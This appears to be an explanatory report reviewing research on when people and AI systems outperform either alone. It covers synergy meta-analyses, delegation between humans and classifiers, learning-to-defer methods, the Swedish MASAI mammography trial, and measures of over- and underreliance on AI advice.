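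About two-thirds of the results come from experiments in which the AI was better. If the split were even, the two synergy figures would nearly cancel out. The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers chose to study. An organisation learns more by finding out which of the first two rows describes its own work than by relying on the overall figure.

### Hotel reviews, birds and satellite images

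Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. Their example comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), for which Cabrera, Perer and Hong ran the same experiment on three tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
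| Naming birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |

Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was a mock-up with planned errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 3 of 10 items from two known weak spots, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks or two similar species of woodpecker. Participants with AI help were told that it was 90% accurate. Some of them also saw a warning on each weak-spot item that gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item. The figures for the human-AI pair in the first two rows come from the participants who saw these warnings.

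The details do not support this explanation. People could tell the woodpeckers apart on their own, but those who saw the AI's answer without a warning did so less accurately than people with no AI. Although people were better than the AI overall, they had not learned when to ignore it. Only the group with warnings did significantly better than people working alone. On satellite images, people outperformed the AI by even more, but using it did not significantly improve their results.

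Participants also made little use of the warnings on the hotel reviews. A review is either real or fake, so anyone told that the AI is right on 20% of a certain type could reverse its answer and be right on 80%. A participant who did this for both types where the AI was weak, and followed the AI otherwise, would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, but the group averaged 69%. The group did better than unaided people because it followed the AI more on the ordinary reviews.

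A simpler explanation is that people mostly keep their own answers, whatever the task. In the previous section's calculation, people on average kept 80% of their correct answers and adopted 34% of the AI's. At those rates, a pair achieves synergy only if the opportunity is between about 0.8 and 1.7 times the risk, a range that lies mostly where the person is more accurate than the AI. The scores above imply that this ratio was at most 0.6 for the hotel reviews and at least 2.7 for the satellite images, so neither could show synergy. For birds it was at least 1.4, which allows synergy of only about one point. The other eight points would have to come from the warnings. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the rates come from other tasks, but it fits all three results without assuming that better performers are better judges of advice.

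### Creation tasks, explanations and confidence

Synergy on creation tasks, such as writing text, was positive on average, but the confidence interval was −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero. The difference in synergy between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well.

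In the supplementary figures, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.52 and AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks, so the AI was probably well behind the people. The advantage of creation tasks may therefore come from people being better than the AI at them, rather than from the type of task. If so, it would shrink as AI improved at writing.

Tasks with numerical answers had the worst result of any answer type, at −0.81. Synergy should have been among the easiest to achieve in these tasks, since the average of two estimates can be more accurate than either. The figure is based on only 24 results, but it suggests that people do not combine a numerical recommendation well with their own estimate.

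Explanations and displayed confidence made no significant difference to synergy, and experts showed no more synergy than other participants. Researchers had put much of their effort into explanations and confidence displays. Vaccaro and colleagues advised them to focus less on these and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

That advice may be premature for explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies to check whether participants could learn from experience. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 studies gave such feedback. When the AI explained its answers, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn whether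 such explanations tend to be right.

The evidence for this is thin. The 0.30 estimate comes from 24 results and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect held, though, when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study characteristics one at a time. Workplaces often resemble the studies without feedback. For example, a radiologist may not learn for months whether a patient had cancer.

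### What the averages leave out

In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. The −0.23 is therefore a result about AI advice and is weak evidence about delegation. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, an AI sorted the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person, and passed on the rest. Together, the AI and people reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote unaided. Synergy averaged 0.22 across the three experiments, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or harms.

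Average performance also doesn't measure protection against rare disasters. A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* raised this objection, noting that error rates of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple software. Vaccaro and colleagues partly accept this, but they cannot tell from their data how often people prevent such errors.

The AI systems also predate mid-2023. Few were generative, and 65 of the results come from simulated AI. Synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, so it remained possible that better AI and better experiments would solve the problem.

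### Whether newer AI changed the result

So far, combining people with generative AI has not produced synergy on average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding new papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. By October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments brought synergy to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

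The synergy figure uses only 171 results from 54 experiments, because fewer than one result in ten included a score for the AI alone. The rest show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. The agents may have made mistakes. A second AI from another company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to be published well after the release of the models they test.

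Augmentation was again larger when the AI performed better alone. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI divided the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so the synergy result (*p* = 0.031) could have appeared by chance.

### Letting software choose between a person and an AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also tested software that picks between people's answers and an AI's, as Shi and colleagues did. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and three to five online workers answered each of 952 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The workers' most common answer was right 49.9% of the time, and the AI's answer 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, was right 69.3% of the time.

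The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. A study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is consistent with no gain. The workers were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given an accuracy of about 78%. But the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so the software could not identify which questions to hand over to the workers, and it used the AI's answer for at least 93% of them. Shi and colleagues had the same problem.

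Xu and colleagues also tried helping the workers on the questions where the AI was least confident. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI's own accuracy was 37.7%, so the workers' lead was less than one question out of the 122 tested. The workers improved by 17 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong, so they improved mostly by adopting its correct answers.

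Shi and colleagues also tried splitting each question between the AI and the worker. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 on graduate-level science and did not change on deception. Splitting a question can help only if the parts still address what matters. In the deception task, the AI split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

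All the participants were lay people working with one small model, so specialists could do better. The study is still a fair warning to organisations that plan to pair a strong AI with inexpensive reviewers.

### An inventory game with clear synergy

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a clear gain in a different kind of task. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants ran a simulated shop and decided how much of a product to order in each period. Unsold stock cost money, and running out meant lost sales. A conventional algorithm recommended each order. In some games, a language model reviewed that recommendation, could change it, and explained its decision.

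| Who decided | Score (based on profit) |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| The participant, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| The language model, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| The language model, with written guidance from the participant every four periods | 0.464 |
| The participant, advised by the language model and the algorithm | 0.534 |

Participants who made the final decision with the model's advice scored about 10% higher than the model alone or participants without its advice, whichever did better. The participants without the advice still had the algorithm's help, so the experiment does not show how an unaided person would have done. Giving the model occasional guidance was no better than leaving it alone, so a manager who replaced case-by-case decisions with periodic instructions would have lost the whole benefit.

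Participants added most where the model failed to account for something in the situation. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as in transit. The model sometimes didn't account for this, and participants ordered more to make up for it. In another game, about selling blazers, they ordered less in summer than the model recommended, and more as autumn approached.

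When people work with an AI, their average score can exceed both the model's score and their own solo average even if no individual beats both. Weak players may copy the model while strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the minimum share of people who did better with the model than either would have done alone. Suppose 70% of people would score no more than 0.5 if each got the better of their own result and the model's, but only 30% score that low when they work with it. At least 40% must then have done better than both. The estimated minimum was 60% of people in one game, and 30% and 36% in the other two. With only about 20 people in each group, though, chance can produce a figure of 10% or 20%. The average individual gain was statistically clear only in the first game.

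Several features of the game favoured synergy. The participants and the model were almost equally good, so relying on either carried little risk. Participants saw the model's reasoning and, after every order, the actual demand. They could also adjust a quantity slightly instead of having to accept or reject it outright. The experiment does not show which of these features mattered.

### Quiz teams that chose between AI agents

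Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held 24 quiz matches between teams of experienced players, each with two AI agents as teammates. The matches involved 23 players and 16 agents. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence and reasons before deciding what to submit.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. Someone who always knew which agent to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly above the 81.2% of questions on which at least one player or agent had started with the right answer. The questions were open-ended, so teams could work out a new answer from the clues in the agents' reasoning, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a correct answer that no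 player or agent had given.

The players were right while both agents were wrong on just 3.6% of questions (81.2 minus 77.6). Most of their contribution came from choosing well between the agents. Stated confidence helped little with this, and players were right 52% of the time when they relied on it. Instead they learned from experience, and the share of disagreements in which they picked the right agent rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

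Agreement could mislead them. If one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

On the other type of question, players and agents raced to answer first, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could silence an agent before it answered. Eight of the nine teams scored more by doing this than they would have by leaving their agents on. Together, the nine teams achieved 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew the results in advance. But teams made 73% of these decisions too late, after the agent had given answers that it would have been better to prevent.

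The conditions favoured combining players and agents. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI and wrote questions on which players and agents would have different strengths. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old by 2026. The best agent answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so an organisation free to use that agent every time might have gained very little from the players. The matches are evidence that experienced people can learn to choose between several fallible AI systems, but weaker evidence that they can improve on the best one.

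### Ideas, writing and other creative work

If the early advantage of creation tasks came from people being better than the AI, it should have faded by now, because people no longer seem to be better. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and generative AI performed about equally well alone on creation tasks. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies published up to January 2025, found no significant difference between people's ideas and those of models up to GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, and a current model may well do better than people.

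Working with AI improves people's creative output. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found small but consistent gains. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, which combined 141 results from 44 studies, also found that people did significantly better with AI than without it. But it had no scores for AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the combination does better than AI by itself. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found that working with AI also makes people's ideas more alike, by a small but significant amount.

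Results in ordinary office work are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies, including field experiments on knowledge workers and on teams, in which AI sometimes improved results and sometimes made them worse. Here too, a firm that wants to know whether its consultants or designers still add something to the AI needs to have the AI's work alone scored by judges who do not know who produced it.

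### Conditions under which combining helps

- **The AI is better than the person, and the aim is only to improve the person's results.** Strong. Both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation in this situation, although the AI alone would usually do better still.
- **The person is as good as the AI or better, and the aim is synergy.** Strong for the older systems, with 370 results behind the contrast between 0.46 and −0.54. The inventory game fits, but the satellite images suggest that the benefit disappears if the person is far ahead.
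- **People find out soon afterwards whether the AI was right, especially if it explains its answers.** Weak. Berger and colleagues had only 10 studies with feedback to go on. The quiz players improved with experience, but no experiment here compared people with and without feedback.
- **People know which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.** Weak. Warnings produced synergy in one of the three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues tested, with about 25 people in each group.
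- **The person and the AI do different parts of the work.** Weak. The 2026 meta-analysis supports it, but Xu and colleagues found large losses as well as large gains.
- **The task is to create something.** Weak for synergy, since the 2024 average could be zero and the AI of that time was probably the weaker party. The evidence that AI improves people's own creative work is much stronger.

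## Deciding which cases go to the person and which to the AI

In most of the experiments so far, a person decided every case with AI advice. An organisation can instead give each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right. To do this, it has to estimate the AI's and the person's chances of being right on each case, because overall accuracy doesn't show which of them is better on a particular case. If a radiologist is right on 70% of scans and an AI on 80%, a hospital that went by these averages would send every scan to the AI, including any that the radiologist was more likely to get right.

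Misjudging the accuracy of either the AI or the person can send cases to the wrong one. Suppose the AI reports 85% confidence on a certain type of scan but is right on only 60% of them, while the radiologist is right on 70%. If the hospital relies on the AI's reported confidence, it leaves those scans with the AI and loses ten percentage points of accuracy on them. It loses the same ten points if it knows the AI is right on 60% but wrongly believes the radiologist is right on only 50%.

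### Three requirements

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied delegation in both directions. They set out three requirements for a person and an AI to beat the better of the two by dividing cases:

- Complementarity exists, so each is better on some cases.
- Whoever delegates recognises which cases those are.
- Whoever delegates acts on this and hands the right cases over.

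Some researchers expect people and AI to complement each other wherever people can't fully explain how they decide, such as when they recognise a dog's breed. Nobody can program such a skill directly, so an AI has to learn it from examples, and it will arrive at different rules from people's and make different mistakes.

Recognizing which cases to hand over depends mainly on metaknowledge, the ability to judge whether one's own answer is right. People who know the answer should keep the case, and people who would get it wrong lose nothing by handing it over, however weak the AI is. Someone with perfect metaknowledge would therefore not need to estimate the AI's chance of being right. People are usually less certain about their own answers, so they do need that estimate. For example, someone with a 60% chance of being right should hand the case to an AI with an 80% chance but not to one with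 a 50% chance.

### When people delegate, and when the AI does

In 2018, Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, participants chose from ten classes, each with a name and 13 example pictures. They earned five cents per correct answer. The AI was an image classifier from Google.

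One group worked alone. Another had an extra button that delegated the image to the AI. These participants knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned the five cents for a delegated image if the AI was right.

In the third arrangement, the AI delegated some images to people. The classifier gives each class a score that can be read as the probability that the class is correct. If the highest score for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, a person classified the image. Otherwise the AI's answer stood. The scores suited this use because the highest score averaged 0.769 across images, close to the AI's actual accuracy of 77 out of 100.

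| Who decided | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling (someone always picks whichever is right) | 89.9% |

The AI gained 10 of the 12.9 available points by delegating. Nearly all of its 146 human partners helped, with only 3 leaving the pair below 77%. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 gave more than 84%. People who could delegate scored 2.4 points higher than those who couldn't, but that difference could be due to chance. They would have scored higher if they had delegated all 100 images.

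People had more to gain from delegating than the AI did. The table implies that the AI was right on about 64% of the images that a person got wrong, while people were right on about 56% of the images that the AI got wrong. People must therefore have done worse because they chose the wrong images to delegate.

Their choices on the hard images support this. On 41 of the images, fewer than 70% of unaided people gave the right answer. Participants delegated these images less than a fifth of the time. They delegated the ones almost everyone got wrong no more often than the ones about two-thirds got right. Among the 59 easier images, they did delegate the harder ones more often.

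### Why people chose the wrong images

People might delegate badly because they lack a good strategy, because they don't want to use an algorithm, or because they can't tell which images they will get wrong. Fügener and colleagues ran a second study with 453 new participants to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. Another was advised to keep images rated 4 and delegate the rest. For a third group, software applied that strategy.

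| Group | Images delegated | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Only the enforced strategy was significantly better than free choice, and neither strategy beat the AI alone. A missing strategy therefore explains little.

Dislike of algorithms also explains little. Participants who were told the strategy delegated more than twice as much, and people in every group delegated more of the images they felt less sure about. The one sign of reluctance was that people rated their certainty higher, whatever the difficulty, when a low rating automatically sent the image to the AI. They may have done this to keep the images for themselves, but a third still went to the AI.

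The remaining explanation is limited metaknowledge. People in the free-choice group had some, since they were right on 43% of the images they kept with a certainty rating of 1 and 87% of those with a rating of 4. But on the hard images, average certainty was almost unrelated to how many people gave the right answer. People could tell easy images from hard ones, but not which of the hard ones they would get right. A manager who urged staff to trust the AI more would not be addressing this problem.

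Feedback did not help in a later study, in which 141 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. They answered 54.4% of images correctly, compared with 53.4% for a group without feedback, and the two groups delegated equally often. This is weak evidence that feedback is useless, because many participants may have paid little attention. Both groups scored far below the earlier participants, and the typical participant delegated only about one image in a hundred. By contrast, the quiz players described earlier did learn which AI agent to believe.

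Information about the task and the AI may help more. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to predict incomes or delegate the prediction to an AI. Some participants saw how incomes were distributed, for instance within an occupation, some saw how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, and some saw both. Seeing only the income distributions led people to delegate less, and seeing only the AI's accuracy led them to delegate more, but neither made a significant difference to the results. Only people who saw both did significantly better, as one would expect if delegating well requires estimating how likely both the person and the AI are to be right.

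Letting the AI delegate to people also helped when the images were harder. Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People alone scored 48%. When the AI delegated with a confidence threshold of 0.50, accuracy reached about 63%, and delegation did better than either the AI or people alone at every threshold below 0.95. The AI's confidence scores were still useful on images unlike those it had trained on.

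But Fügener and colleagues constructed the AI's delegation results afterwards, using answers from participants who had classified all 100 images, easy and hard, without knowing that an AI would use only some of their answers. At work, the person would see mainly the hard cases. They suggest that this could make the job more interesting, but it could also make it more tiring, and the experiment tested neither. The person also cannot choose which cases to see, so a confident mistake by the AI never reaches anyone who could correct it.

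### Choosing between automation, advice and people alone

A manager also has options that these experiments didn't offer, such as having the AI advise a person on a case or having several people work on it. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, built a model for choosing among all the options. The choice depends on two kinds of complementarity. *Between-task complementarity* means that the AI is better on some cases and people on others, which favours dividing the cases. *Within-task complementarity* means that people accept correct advice more readily than incorrect advice on the same case, which favours AI advice.

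For one type of case, let *p* be the AI's chance of being right and *h* the unaided person's. As before, *k* is the share of correct answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, and *a* is the share of correct advice that they adopt when they would have been wrong. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta prove that automation beats AI advice when

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*h* / (1 − *h*)] > *k* / (1 − *a*).

For a single type of case, advice beats the unaided person when the AI's odds of being right, divided by the person's, are greater than (1 − *k*) / *a*. This is the earlier condition for a pair to beat the AI, with the person and the AI swapped, and it assumes that their errors are independent within that type.

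At the average rates used earlier (*k* = 0.80, *a* = 0.34), if a person is right on 70% of such cases, advice is the best option only when the AI is right on between about 58% and 74% of them. Below that range the person should work alone, and above it the AI should. The range is much wider for people who use advice well. At the rates of the clinicians who read spinal X-rays (*k* = 0.90, *a* = 0.81), it would run from about 22% to 92%.

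To test the model, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta reused data from a 2019 experiment, published in 2021, in which people classified 100 images either alone or with AI advice. They estimated how accurate each option would be from the AI's score for the image. Their formulas give these results for three levels of the score:

| AI's score | AI alone | One person alone | One person with AI advice | Five people without AI |
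|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 53% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 63% | 68% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 73% | 94% | 87% |

Five people beat one advised person at the middle score as well, but they cost five times as much effort. The model therefore works with a fixed supply of human judgements. With 100 judgements for 100 images, the best allocation was:

- the 64 images with the highest AI scores to the AI alone
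- the next 16 to one person each, with AI advice
- the 20 hardest to four or five people each, without AI.

This allocation scored 19.5 percentage points higher than one unaided person per image, compared with gains of 8.9 points for full automation and 11.7 for AI advice on every image. Nearly all of the 19.5-point gain came from deciding which images needed people. In the breakdown by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, replacing people with AI added 16.9 points, moving the freed people to other images added 3.0, and AI advice subtracted 0.4.

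The gain also depended heavily on the mix of cases, as their subgroups show:

| Subgroup | AI on everything | AI advice on everything | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |

Dividing the work was no better than full automation when the AI was much stronger than people, or when both struggled with the same images. An organisation whose AI outperforms its staff on almost every type of case will probably gain little, at least in accuracy, from dividing cases between them, even if it divides them well.

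The best allocation also depends on what else people could do with their time. Including the value of that other work in the model leads to automating more cases and using AI advice on fewer. A hospital short of radiologists might therefore automate scans that a hospital with spare staff would not.

These results come from a simulation. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta estimated the accuracies from the same images they used to evaluate the allocation, so the gain on new cases could be smaller. But the split was fairly stable, coming out as 61, 21 and 18 when they used data from people who had also seen the AI's certainty.

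### Training a model to hand cases over

The threshold rule uses one figure for people's accuracy on every case. A method called learning to defer replaces that figure with an estimate for each case, by training a model on an expert's past answers as well as the correct ones. If a radiologist is good at judging dense breast tissue but poor at judging tiny calcium deposits, the model can learn to send the radiologist only the first kind of scan. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced this version of the problem. The training can also include the cost of consulting each expert.

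Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a standard way to decide which cases go to the person. The model scores each possible answer and an extra option, "defer", with the scores adding up to 1. Training raises the score of the correct answer in each case, and also raises the score for "defer" if the expert got that case right. The model then gives a new case to the expert if "defer" has the highest score.

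This method gives each case to whichever of the two, expert or AI, is more likely to be right. Let *e* be the expert's chance of being right on a case. The training penalty is lowest when each answer's score equals its probability divided by (1 + *e*), and the score for deferring equals *e* / (1 + *e*). Because the divisor is the same, the score for deferring is highest when the expert is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. If the AI's best answer has an 80% chance of being right and the radiologist has a 90% chance, the scores are 0.80/1.90 = 0.42 and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47, so the model defers to the radiologist.

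Real models only approximate these scores. A score of 0.47 for deferring implies that the expert is right about 90% of the time, but a score of 0.60 would imply an impossible 150%, and the training method doesn't prevent such scores. Mou and colleagues list this miscalibration among the problems later methods have tried to fix.

Good calibration is not enough to decide which cases a person should take if the AI's confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence on each of 100 scans. It gets all 75 ordinary scans right but only 15 of the 25 unusual ones, so its confidence is accurate overall. A radiologist would get 80% of either kind right. Because the AI's confidence is higher than 80%, the hospital leaves all 100 scans with it and gets 90 right. If the hospital had sent the 25 unusual scans to the radiologist, it would have got 95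 right. The software that chose between people and AI in the studies by Shi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues failed for the same reason.

The estimate of the expert's accuracy can also be wrong, because most methods assume that this accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A model trained on the day's average would send the radiologists too few scans early on and too many later.

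One solution is to tell the model whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases. This did better than standard learning to defer in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated, with accuracy that changed over time. The method also needs someone to establish the correct answer soon after each decision. In cancer screening that can take months, which is too slow to detect that an expert is tired one morning.

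Staff turnover is a more ordinary problem. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) point out in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that the usual methods need large sets of cases labelled by every expert, and substantial retraining when the group of experts changes. Their alternative takes the answers that the AI rates as plausible for a case and picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. It requires no training and used up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert in their tests. A hospital with three radiologists could collect that many labels more easily, but the method still relies on the AI to include the right answer in its list.

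### The Swedish mammography trial

Mammography screening provides the strongest evidence from real use, although a radiologist still reads every scan. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) instead used an AI's risk score, from 1 to 10, to decide how many would read each one. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

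About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is roughly 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction measured in the trial.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022 and followed them for two years. The cancer counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

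| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (missed or absent at screening, found before the next round or within two years) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether fewer readings would mean more missed cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 1.20. The trial therefore shows that reducing the number of readings did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It doesn't establish the 12% reduction that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced, because the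 true rate could also be somewhat higher than with standard reading.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but its value to patients is harder to judge. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Two large, randomly assigned groups should develop about the same number of cancers, so, chance aside, most of the additional ones were either cancers that standard screening would have found later or cancers that would never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many there were of each kind.

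The trial also can't show which part of the system helped. The AI both divided the work and gave the radiologists its marks, and no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to comparing AI alone with AI assisting a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04, while one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many.

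Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening. MASAI's results may differ elsewhere, because the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. England has started a larger trial involving nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

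This arrangement is weakest when a cancer gets a low risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the AI version used in MASAI on past mammograms. The AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers. No score could flag every interval cancer, because many are not visible at screening, but estimates cited by ecancer suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of them. A hospital that adopts the rule can check for such misses by sending a random sample of low-score scans to a second radiologist.

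## Giving people AI advice they can use well

The most common way of combining people and AI is to give people AI advice. This can fail when people follow wrong advice (overreliance) or disregard correct advice (underreliance). An organisation can influence both by training people and by changing when the advice appears and how it is worded, but many changes that reduce one increase the other.

### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

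Overreliance and underreliance can be calculated from the rates *k* and *a* in the earlier sections. Overreliance is 1 − *k*, the share of a person's correct answers that wrong advice overturns. Underreliance is 1 − *a*, the share of correct advice that a mistaken person rejects. For the radiologist in the running example, overreliance was 50% and underreliance was 45%.

Published figures may not be comparable with these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that nearly half used a broader definition of overreliance, which counts any wrong final answer that matches the AI's. By that definition the radiologist's figure is 75%, because it includes the ten scans that the AI got wrong and the radiologist would have got wrong anyway.

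Some of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but this doesn't show whether the advice was right. Surveys of trust also don't show whether advice changes what people do. In an experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were about the same in all three groups.

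When the answer is a number, researchers measure how far people move towards the advice. If a radiologist first puts a tumour at 17 mm, the AI says 24 mm and the radiologist settles on 20.5 mm, the weight on the advice is 3.5 ÷ 7 = 0.5. An average weight of 0.5 may come from two groups, one that follows the advice completely and one that ignores it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* that people seem to decide first whether to use advice at all, and then how far to move. Labelling identical advice as coming from an AI or from people mainly affected the first decision. For example, most participants thought people were better than AI at spotting sarcasm, and on that task they used advice more often when it was labelled as coming from people.

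Accepting one wrong AI recommendation does not prove bad judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. A hospital should therefore judge its radiologists on their error rates over many cases, not on a single bad outcome.

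### Why reducing one often increases the other

The radiologist who accepts the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements, regardless of the scan, has *k* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.7. If the hospital warns the radiologist about AI errors and acceptance falls to 40%, *k* rises to 0.6 and *a* falls to 0.4. Overreliance drops by 30 percentage points, but underreliance rises by the same amount. In the running example, both are right on 60 of 100 scans, only the radiologist on 10 and only the AI on 20, so accuracy falls from 77% to 74%. The warning makes the radiologist more sceptical but no better at judging advice. A design improves judgement only if it raises the sum of *k* and *a*.

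People rely too little on AI advice in some tasks and too much in others. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants gave AI recommendations too little weight, although the AI was often more accurate than they were. Difficult tasks can make people rely on advice more. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson asked about 1,500 people to estimate how many people were in a photograph. Participants put more weight on advice when the photograph was hard, which was also when they were least able to check it. The increase was larger when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. In one experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice only about 0.14 less weight than perfect advice when it was labelled "algorithm", and 0.11 less when it was labelled "crowd".

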